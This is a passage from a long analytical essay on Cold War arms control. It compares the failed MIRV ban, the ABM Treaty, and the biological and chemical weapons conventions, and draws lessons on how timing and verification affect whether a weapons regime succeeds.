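The same delay improved the prospects for limiting ABM systems. The Soviet Union was approaching parity in missiles and losing enthusiasm for missile defence. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, cites an August 1970 CIA report that Moscow had scaled back its system. The CIA thought Soviet planners had probably recognised that an attacker could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors.

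American support was weak too. Nixon wanted a system called Safeguard, which would at first mainly protect missile silos. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to block it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

### What a satellite could not see

A MIRV must be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it, and a rival can observe the tests. Radars and other sensors can track the warheads as they separate and come down in different places. Once the missile is in its silo, its nose cone hides the warheads, so satellites can count the silos but cannot tell a missile with three warheads from a missile with one. An American intelligence estimate of July 1968 distinguished between observing tests and observing deployed missiles a month before the first MIRV test.

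A MIRV ban would have been easiest to verify if it had stopped the tests before either side finished them. Once testing was complete, verifying a ban on deployment would have required inspectors to examine missiles at close range, which would have revealed more than the number of warheads. By 1977 both sides had deployed MIRVs widely, and Potter (1977) found that critics and supporters of the earlier American policy tended to agree that a future ban had poor prospects.

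Flight tests were not perfectly clear evidence either. To win votes for Safeguard, the White House wanted to show that the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on its largest missile, the SS-9. The CIA director, Richard Helms, said that the Soviet Union had not tested any. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration’s Decision to Bully the CIA* describes how the White House pressed him for most of 1969 until he weakened his agency's estimates. The agency had read the tests correctly, since the Soviet Union did not begin MIRV tests until 1973. But an agreement based on such evidence would still have depended on political leaders accepting their experts' findings.

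Wheeler raised a more technical objection, that the Soviet Union might secretly test MIRVs on a shorter-range missile. Helms thought he could probably give timely warning of any cheating large enough to change the strategic balance.

### Two bans that did not match

In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution by Senator Edward Brooke that urged the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. That month, the American and Soviet delegations in Vienna each proposed a MIRV ban.

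| Activity | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

Each country's proposal protected its own position. The United States had done most of its MIRV testing, so under its proposal it could have stopped testing the weapons and kept producing them. The Soviet Union had not begun testing, and its proposal would have left it free to catch up. American officials later defended their terms in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which was prepared to explain the agreements. It argues that the United States had tried to limit the activities that were easiest to check, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production but would not admit the inspectors needed to verify the ban.

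That is a fair criticism of the Soviet proposal, but it does not explain why the Americans demanded inspectors for a ban on flight tests. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. In December 1970 the committee suggested adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet terms, and noted that the United States had never proposed such a ban without on-site inspection, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive (1970).

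By then the offer had lost most of its value to Moscow. The United States had completed its MIRV tests that summer, so a test ban would have stopped only the Soviet programme. The US Air Force had begun installing Minuteman III missiles, the first with MIRVs, in June 1970, though Kieninger gives 1971–72 as the planned deployment date.

### Whether Washington wanted a ban

Several people inside the American government explained the problem while there was still time to act. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, proposed in 1969 that both sides "stop where we are" on missile launchers, ABM systems and MIRVs. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, advised his superiors at the State Department that a MIRV ban with very low levels of ABM systems would serve American security best. Nixon did not let Smith present his plan, and he barred the delegation from raising MIRVs at the first round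 of talks in Helsinki.

Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kieninger argues that Kissinger added on-site inspections to the April 1970 proposal for a MIRV ban so that Moscow would refuse it. The White House could then tell Congress that it had offered a ban.

American officials expressed fear as well as ambition. At the June 1969 meeting, Nixon asked whether it would bother Wheeler to stop testing for a year. Wheeler said it would, because the Americans were not yet satisfied with their MIRVs and the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, added that the Soviets might have moved ahead if all their tests had succeeded. Nixon also remarked that the ability to strike first and hit enemy weapons "can be an asset". Officials who feared a Soviet lead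 had a reason to want both sides to stop, so fear alone does not explain why they resisted a ban.

Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban on MIRVs. Its delegates did not raise MIRVs in Helsinki either, and Kieninger relies on American sources, many of them left by officials who had wanted a ban. A ban in 1969 would have left the Soviet Union behind in experience, though not in deployed weapons. Even so, Washington never tested Soviet willingness by offering a ban without inspectors. Washington's wish to keep its lead explains the decisions of 1969 and 1970 better than the shortage of time does.

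### Why ABM systems were easier

Nixon and Kissinger did not want strict ABM limits either. In May 1969 Kissinger advised against an ABM ban because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. But Congress was reluctant to pay for a large ABM system, whereas MIRVs were fitted to missiles the country already owned. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed limiting each side to defending its capital, and the Soviet delegation showed interest almost at once. According to Burr, Nixon and Kissinger had probably expected a refusal and hoped to use it to win more money for Safeguard.

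The final treaty allowed each side two sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field. The Defense Department's official history puts the limit at 100 interceptors per site. The treaty banned nationwide defences and systems based at sea, in the air or in space. It also restricted radars, which helped with verification because large radars take years to build and satellites can detect them. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and Congress soon closed the American one in North Dakota.

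The ABM Treaty was early only in that neither side had widely deployed a missile defence. The Soviet Union was already building its Moscow defence before anyone had flown a MIRV, so if novelty made weapons easy to ban, MIRVs should have been the easier case. Instead, the superpowers limited missile defences, which were expensive, visible and of doubtful effectiveness, and kept MIRVs, which were cheap, useful and easy to hide.

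The order of the agreements also mattered. Limiting Soviet defences removed the main public reason for MIRVs, but by May 1972 the United States was already deploying them and wanted them for other targets. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, had observed in July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept an ABM system around Moscow.

### Kissinger's second thoughts

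Before MIRVs, the 1,710 American missiles on land and in submarines could hit at most 1,710 separate targets. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that they would carry about 5,900 warheads under the new agreement, against about 3,700 on the Soviet side. The agreement let the Soviet Union have over 1,600 land-based missiles to America's 1,054. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

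But Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. In 1969 Smith's agency calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the American silos. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973, began deploying them in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In March 1973 Kissinger warned a colleague of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs remained unlimited. In May he proposed a halt to Soviet tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States as the only country with them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him. In December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

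A ban on MIRVs could no longer be verified easily, but some limits were still possible. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline on a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, any missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs counted as carrying them, so nobody had to look inside the missiles to count them. This rule could cap the number of such missiles but could not remove the warheads. The START II treaty of 1993, signed a quarter of a century after the first MIRV test, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, with on-site inspections.

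START II never took effect, partly because the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration regarded that treaty as a Cold War relic that prevented the United States from defending itself against future North Korean or Iraqi missiles. Russia still valued it as a source of stability. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, thirty years after Nixon signed the treaty. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

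## Biological and chemical weapons, 1968–1997

On 10 April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for signature. It bans a whole category of weapon but creates no body to check that the weapons are gone. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993, has an inspectorate that can demand entry to any site in a member state. Diplomats had long negotiated over both kinds of weapon together. They then split the talks, quickly accepted a weak agreement on biological weapons, and waited another twenty years for a strong one on chemical weapons. The two treaties are the closest available thing to a controlled comparison between acting early and waiting, although the two kinds of weapon were never quite alike.

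### How the talks split

Biological weapons spread disease-causing microbes or toxins, the poisons that living things make. Chemical weapons, such as mustard gas and nerve agents, poison people directly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war. The original proposal covered only gas, and the United Nations credits Poland with suggesting that it also cover biological methods. Governments could still make and store both kinds, and several reserved the right to use them in retaliation. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these reservations turned the protocol into little more than a promise not to use the weapons first.

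After the Second World War, talks on banning biological and chemical weapons together made no progress. In August 1968, a month after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, and it submitted a draft treaty in July 1969. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected. Soviet delegates argued that the two kinds of weapon had always belonged together and, according to NTI, that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. This was an early version of the argument that a partial agreement makes a fuller one harder to reach.

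President Nixon then gave up the American biological programme without waiting for a treaty. Both superpowers had advanced biological capabilities by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). The American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But Congress was increasingly critical of the Army's use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, and more than 6,000 sheep had died near a testing ground in Utah in March 1968. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins. He kept the chemical arsenal, promising only that the United States would not use lethal chemicals first.

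Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons acted too slowly and unpredictably to be of much use in war, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack on the United States. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from another weapon of mass destruction, particularly one that poorer countries might be able to copy. The United States therefore had good reason to want a ban on biological weapons even if the Soviet Union gave nothing in return.

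On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their objection and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The U.S. State Department called this a "substantial shift toward our position". The two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August, and the Geneva committee had a final text by 28 September, six months after the Soviet reversal.

### What the founders left out

The British draft banned the use of biological weapons outright and provided for an automatic UN investigation if a state complained of an attack, but the superpowers removed both provisions. According to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, Henry Hainworth, the British delegate, objected that states with reservations to the Geneva Protocol would keep a legal right to retaliate with weapons they had promised not to own. Other parties might then become suspicious of innocent laboratory work. The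 US Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted the loss of the ban on use. In November 1971 a British MP asked the government to restore the automatic investigation. According to Hansard (1971), the record of Parliament, the minister, Joseph Godber, replied that the text covered much the same ground as the British draft but stemmed directly from the Soviet one.

The final text lets a state that suspects a violation complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the three sponsoring governments has a veto. American officials knew this procedure was weak. Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that inspections would have to be extraordinarily intrusive to work, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union. Since biological weapons had "questionable utility", all the agencies considered the complaint procedure "the only attainable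 system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". He added that the convention would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted.

The superpowers had banned orbital bombs without inspectors on much the same reasoning, that a cheater would gain too little. But a cheater acts on its own estimate of the gain, and Kissinger was relying on an American one. With the invented numbers used earlier for orbital bombs, deterring a state that expects to gain 13 requires no chance of detection, but deterring one that expects to gain 20 requires a 29 per cent chance. If Washington puts the gain at 13 and Moscow privately puts it at 20, Washington will think a treaty without inspectors is safe when it won't deter Moscow.

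France refused to sign the convention. Its delegate told the United Nations in November 1971 that the treaty was a first step towards "disarmament without control". He complained that it banned weapons nobody was likely to use, gave a false impression of progress, and set a dangerous precedent for later agreements. Checking compliance would depend on each country's own intelligence, which favoured the powers with the most of it. France nevertheless outlawed biological weapons at home in June 1972, and it joined the convention in 1984.

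The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975. The US Senate had delayed its approval, partly because of a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

### The programme behind the signature

In 1973, between signing the convention and ratifying it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation at the centre of a new biological weapons programme. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it had more than 50,000 staff, stockpiled enormous quantities of deadly pathogens and prepared some for delivery by intercontinental missile. It ran until 1991 and was many times larger than the programme the Americans had given up.

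In April 1979 an accident almost exposed the Soviet biological weapons program when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When Soviet doctors presented that account in Washington in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon's government to give up biological weapons. Meselson later led a team to the city, and in 1994 it reported in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible, after thirteen years in which Western governments could not prove that the outbreak came from a weapons site.

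Western intelligence learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* reports that Yeltsin then admitted the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme throughout the Cold War.

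Wasil and colleagues blame the long deception on the lack of inspections and the reliance on states' own reports. They are right about why it went undetected, but the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in 1971, so the choice then was between a treaty without inspections and no treaty. The Soviet programme could have grown just as large without a treaty. The treaty also did not cause the United States to give up its biological weapons, because Nixon had decided to do that more than two years earlier.

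The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had kept its word. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his Soviet colleagues did not believe Nixon had really ended the American programme. Inspectors could have shown them that he had. Without that evidence, they could tell themselves that they were keeping up with a rival that was also cheating.

### Three attempts to add inspections

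Members of the Biological Weapons Convention first tried exchanging annual reports. From 1987 these were supposed to cover their high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. For many years most members did not submit them, and nobody checked the reports that arrived.

The second attempt came after Yeltsin's admission, when Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. They visited civilian sites, but the Russian military never opened its laboratories, and the arrangement had lapsed by the late 1990s.

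The third was the most ambitious. In 1991 the members asked a group of experts, VEREX, to examine methods of verification. Formal negotiations followed in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft protocol that provided for compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected breaches and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected it in July. Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". His government also feared that inspectors would expose the secrets of American drug companies and of its own defence research. In September *The New York Times* reported that some of this research was secret and, in the view of some experts, came close to the limits of the convention.

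Coe and Vaynman's model shows how both complaints can be true, that inspectors would see too little and that they would see too much. For biology, the least access that would catch a cheat may be more than an honest state can safely allow. Iraq's record supports Mahley's point that inspectors would see too little. After 1991, UN inspectors had powers there that no undefeated country would have granted, yet Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme until July 1995.

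Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, writes that the collapse stymied discussion of verification for decades, until a working group of the convention's members spent three days on the subject in December 2023. The convention gained a three-person support office in 2006. The WHO and similar bodies can advise the parties on a suspicious outbreak, but UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) notes that such advice does not determine whether a state has complied.

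Russia made the first formal complaint under the procedure in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. That November, the Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Most governments thought the accusation was baseless, but they had no inspectorate that could visit the laboratories and confirm this.

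That working group held its second-to-last session in August 2026 and had five negotiating days left to agree recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a body to track new science but remained far apart on export controls, because some states want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to refuse it. Any verification scheme will also face a harder technical problem than the 2001 scheme did. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) warns that the traditional tools, lists of dangerous microbes and visits to laboratories, are increasingly inadequate.

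The Biological Weapons Convention's definition of what it bans has held up much better than its enforcement. It covers any microbe or toxin, in any quantity, that has no peaceful justification. Genetic engineering began in earnest the year after the signing, and the definition covered its products without amendment. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls this standard resilient but attributes the lack of verification to the difficulty of proving the intent behind a laboratory's work. A list of banned microbes would have made inspection easier but would soon have gone out of date.

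### Chemical weapons wait

The biological treaty obliges its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. For this reason, Senator Edmund Muskie welcomed the draft of August 1971 in the Congressional Record as a first step. On 28 March 1972, two weeks before the biological treaty was signed, the Soviet Union took the next step by proposing a chemical treaty modelled on it, again without inspectors.

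Washington and London turned down the Soviet proposal to ban chemical weapons without inspection. A press archive, CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists the Associated Press headline of 19 April, "Britain Joins U.S. in Barring Soviet Ban on Chemical Arms". Nine days earlier, the two governments had accepted a biological weapons ban without inspection, so French fears that it would set a precedent proved wrong, at least in this case. The Western governments took chemical weapons more seriously because armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War, both alliances had trained to fight with them, and a secret Soviet stock could have made a difference in a European war.

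The United States and the Soviet Union held private talks on chemical weapons from 1976 to 1980 but disagreed about inspections. The talks did not resume after the invasion of Afghanistan and the election of Ronald Reagan, although the committee in Geneva kept working on a text.

In 1983 Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops, and later nerve agents. UN investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984. In March 1988 Iraqi chemical weapons killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. By the time the war ended later that year, they had also killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians. Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but the Security Council never punished it for the breach. The attacks led Western suppliers to coordinate their export controls from 1985 and made a full ban more urgent, but they did not lead to one while the superpowers still disagreed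 about inspections.

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft in Geneva that demanded inspections at very short notice with no right of refusal. Critics suspected that the United States was counting on the Soviet Union to reject it. The Soviet Union rejected the idea at first, but in August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory challenge inspections, in which one state can demand the inspection of a suspect site in another. In October Soviet officers showed foreign diplomats their chemical munitions at the Shikhany base on the Volga.

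The United States then had second thoughts about its own proposal, as it did in the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. It resumed making chemical weapons in December 1987, after an 18-year break. In 1991 it joined Britain, Japan and Australia in proposing weaker rules for challenge inspections. Under the compromise, called "managed access", a state must let inspectors in, but it can cover equipment, turn off computers and negotiate over which rooms they see. It can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to give them access inside the site.

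The United States and the Soviet Union made most of their concessions on chemical weapons before the Soviet Union broke up. They exchanged data on their stocks from 1989, and in June 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. In May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, in which American troops had feared Iraqi gas, President Bush gave up his demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris the following January. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. Russia ratified it that November.

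| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | April 1972 | January 1993 |
| Entered into force | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| Use in war | Left to the Geneva Protocol | Banned |
| Declarations | None in the treaty, annual reports since 1987 | Compulsory for weapons and for many chemical plants |
| Destruction of stocks | Each state acts alone | Inspectors watch |
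| Inspections | None | Routine visits and challenge inspections |
| Permanent staff | None until 2006, then three | About 500 |

### What the inspectors achieved

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, enforces the 1993 treaty and oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munitions in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The OPCW had 193 member states in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

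Inspectors have been much less successful with weapons that governments hid. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, and declared 26 sites. According to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons now has reason to believe there were about 100 more. Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using gas after Syria joined, and the organisation's members suspended the country's vote in 2021. After Assad fell in 2024, the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The members restored Syria's vote in July 2026.

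Russia is a worse problem because it can protect itself. A few months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, an attack in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian agents, which Moscow denies. At the members' conference in November 2026, Britain also accused Russian forces of using riot control agents as a weapon in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. The British speech, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, cites a Ukrainian investigation whose methods the OPCW's staff endorsed. Britain is one of Ukraine's main supporters, and it was still asking the OPCW to identify those responsible.

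No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest verification measure, in its first 25 years, even over Syria or Salisbury. A government that requests one and finds nothing looks foolish and invites a request in return. The US Congress also passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, although the treaty allows no refusal.

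Still, the chemical treaty differs greatly from the biological one. OPCW staff kept reporting gaps in Syria's declaration while Assad was in power, and their investigators publicly attributed several attacks to his air force. Members could then impose a mild penalty. Under the biological treaty, no one had the authority to start an investigation when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk.

### Did the weak treaty block a stronger one?

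On one argument, the early biological treaty removed the reason to do preparatory work on verification, so its members missed the best opportunity they were going to get. The evidence is mainly the order of events. Between 1972 and 1991 governments held no negotiations on verifying the biological ban, while they discussed verifying a chemical ban in most years. *The Times* of London greeted the biological treaty's signing with an editorial headed "One Horror is Put Aside", and governments seem to have taken much the same view. When Soviet policy on inspections changed in 1987, chemical negotiators had a long draft and years of technical work to build on. Biological negotiators had neither, and by the time they had a draft, in 2001, a new American administration disliked the whole approach.

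That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the weapons differed from the start in ways that would have produced much the same result. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter in a major war requires thousands of tonnes of weapons, along with factories, depots and trained troops. A dangerous biological programme can be much smaller and can share buildings with ordinary medical research. Chemical weapons are therefore easier for inspectors to detect. The great powers also thought chemical weapons more useful, so they demanded better proof of compliance before giving them up. CBW Events notes that many governments justified separating the two bans by pointing to differences between them. These governments chose to deal with biological weapons quickly because they expected that to be easy, whereas a reliable comparison would need the choice to have been random.

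The same governments negotiated both treaties, and suspicions about Sverdlovsk gave Western governments another reason to insist on chemical inspections. If the biological treaty's failure made the chemical one stronger, then part of the benefit of waiting on chemical weapons came from having acted early on biological weapons.

The 1990s offer a better test than the 1970s because by then the politics had become friendlier for controlling both kinds of weapon. Washington and Moscow accepted chemical inspectors, but Russian generals kept their biological laboratories closed and the United States rejected the protocol. The end of the rivalry may have been necessary for strong inspections, but it was clearly not enough to secure them for biological weapons. The technical problem of inspecting laboratories, which would have existed without the 1972 treaty, explains more of that failure than the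 treaty does.

Negotiating on chemical and biological weapons together, as the Soviet Union first wanted, might have led to a single convention in 1993 with some inspection of biological sites. It might equally have led to no convention, if drug companies and defence laboratories had objected to the biological part. Either way, there would have been no biological ban for twenty years. Even unenforced, the ban had some value because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to conceal its arsenal, and a government cannot openly threaten anyone with weapons it denies having. When Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme, he was admitting to a breach of law, which he promised to end.

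Waiting for the chemical treaty also had a drawback, though probably a smaller one than one might infer from the dates. A ban without inspectors in 1972 would hardly have restrained Iraq, which ignored the Geneva Protocol, or the Soviet leadership, which was about to violate the biological treaty on a huge scale. Such a ban might have led the United States to destroy its stockpile earlier and left the country more exposed if the Soviet Union had cheated.

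The failure of 2001 is the clearest case of one attempt hindering the next. Members of the 1972 biological treaty tried for a strong agreement, failed, and then avoided the subject for more than twenty years. The treaty did at least bring them together every few years, and those meetings produced the 1991 expert group and the present working group. But it gave them no organisation to enlarge, whereas the founders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had the IAEA. The biological treaty's members have had to negotiate by consensus over whether to create an inspectorate at all, and any government with something to hide can block it.

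## What the cases show side by side

The IAEA and the biological treaty both started weak, but only the IAEA grew stronger, so the first is an argument for founding early and the second is an argument against it. Comparing the cases makes it harder to rely on just one. The table includes two failed proposals, the Baruch Plan and the ban on MIRVs (missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads). The year is when a treaty opened for signature, the IAEA's statute took effect, or governments made the failed proposal. Détente was the easing of American-Soviet tension that began in the late 1960s.

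| Case | Year | State of the rivalry | Maturity of the technology | States with the capability | Shock beforehand | Verification at birth | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Hardening between recent allies | Bomb a year old | 1 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | International ownership and inspection (proposed) | Never founded |
| IAEA | 1957 | Thaw after Stalin, then Hungary | Bomb mature, civil power new | 3 | None recent | Right to inspect aided projects, no visits until 1962 | Much stronger, with inspectors in many states |
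| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Warm spell between Berlin crises | No weapons there yet | 12 working there | None | Any place at any time | Intact |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Thaw | Mature | 4 | Cuban missile crisis | Each side's own sensors | In force, underground tests continuing |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Vietnam War, but workable relations | Rockets mature, no bombs in orbit | 2 able to orbit a bomb | Missile crisis, four years earlier | Each side's own means, visits only on the Moon | In force, no known bomb in orbit |
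| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Vietnam War, but workable relations | Mature | 5 | Missile crisis and China's first test | IAEA inspectors in non-nuclear states | Most states inside, secret sites undetected |
| MIRV ban | 1970 | Early détente | American tests nearly finished | 1 | None | Rivals disagreed over inspectors | Never founded |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Détente | First systems, of doubtful value | 2 | None | Satellites and radar | In force, one site allowed each |
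| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Détente | Advanced, thought unreliable | At least 2 | None on a large scale | None | No inspectors, huge Soviet violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Cold War over | Old and much used | Several | Iraqi gas attacks | Routine and challenge inspections | Most declared stocks destroyed, some hidden |

Some of these entries are rough. Nobody knows exactly how many states had biological or chemical weapons, and another writer might call 1967 a thaw.

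### How the theories fare

Rivals founded seven of these regimes during the Cold War, which shows that it can be done. None of the seven let either superpower inspect military sites on the other's home territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, but by then Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy.

The cases give much less support to the advice to act while a technology is young. The bomb was new in 1946 and the MIRV was new in 1970, but proposals to control them failed. Chemical weapons were the oldest technology on the list and got the strongest treaty. Novelty helped in Antarctica and in orbit, where officers had no weapons to lose, but neither place offered much military advantage. Only one case, the Baruch Plan, tests the advice to act before rivalry hardens, and it failed too.

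Both failures came when only one state had the weapon, while every regime that succeeded had at least two states with the capability. That fits Young's argument about uncertainty, since everyone can see who will gain when one state is clearly ahead. But two failures are weak evidence for a rule, especially as both involved weapons that the United States badly wanted to keep. A state that is well ahead in a technology can also found a regime with friendly states, as the United States did in 1964 with Intelsat, the international satellite communications body. Its partners were mostly allies, and the Soviet bloc later formed its own network.

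If the pattern is real, the advice to found a regime "before the capability has spread" is ambiguous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after the bomb had spread to the other superpower but before it had spread to most countries able to build one. That was a good moment because the two main holders had a shared advantage to protect, which they didn't have in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

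Fearon's prediction that states argue longest over strong and lasting rules mostly holds. The biological treaty, which had no inspectors, took six months once Moscow had dropped its objection, while the chemical treaty, which had them, took about twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty had the most open inspections, yet formal talks lasted only six weeks. This still fits Fearon's argument, which is about how much the parties stand to gain or lose, because there was little for inspectors to find in Antarctica. Koremenos's argument for expiry dates is harder to judge, since only the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term.

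Coe and Vaynman's account fits the verification column best. In every regime founded before 1987, the superpowers checked each other from a distance, sent inspectors to third countries, opened places with no secrets, or went without checks because they thought cheating would gain little. But their theory does not explain the failure to ban MIRVs. Radars could observe the flight tests, yet the United States still would not offer a test ban without inspectors. The ability to verify an agreement seems necessary when the weapon matters, but it does not make the leader want an agreement.

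The earlier worked example depended on how often a weak regime grows stronger. Four of the regimes here had little or no inspection at first: the IAEA, the test ban, the space treaty and the biological treaty. Only the IAEA became much stronger within twenty years. If a weak pact has a one-in-four chance of growing from a value of 2 to a value of 8, trying now is worth 2.59 in that example and waiting is worth 3. Counting only growth undervalues the test ban and the space treaty, which did their limited jobs without growing. Still, the cases suggest that founders should not count on growth. Even the IAEA, which had a staff, a budget and a board, grew only after the superpowers found a use for it.

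### Studies with more cases

Ten cases are few, and several researchers have gathered more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, with the date, legal form, motive and outcome of each. They do not test the list statistically, but use it to argue that control succeeds when states find a weapon more horrible than useful, the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few states have to agree.

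Their list includes 16 attempts from before 1945 with a known outcome. Eight of these broadly held, three were short-lived and five failed. Of the 20 they place in the Cold War, 14 broadly held, three held for a time and later collapsed, two partly succeeded and one failed. The list makes the Cold War look like an unusually good time for arms control, but it omits the Baruch Plan and the MIRV ban, and its ratings are generous. It counts the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", although one exception was the huge Soviet programme.

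Scharre and Lamberth describe the record of bans on new weapons as mixed. They don't label which bans were pre-emptive, but about ten of those they list concern weapons or places that armies had barely begun to use. The three from 1899 and 1907, on explosives dropped from balloons, gas shells and the bombing of undefended cities, all failed or soon lapsed. The seven since 1959 have held so far. They cover Antarctica, orbit, the Moon, the seabed, changing the environment to harm an enemy, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind.

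The delegates of 1899 were guessing how useful the new weapons would be and how armies would use them. They banned gas only in projectiles, so in April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that it had broken no rule. Aircraft proved far more useful than the delegates had expected. Most of the later bans cover things of little military value, though Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers and environmental weapons would have been useful. They attribute the success of these two bans partly to narrow drafting. The laser ban, for example, still allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining a new weapon by its intended effect, because technical details will change.

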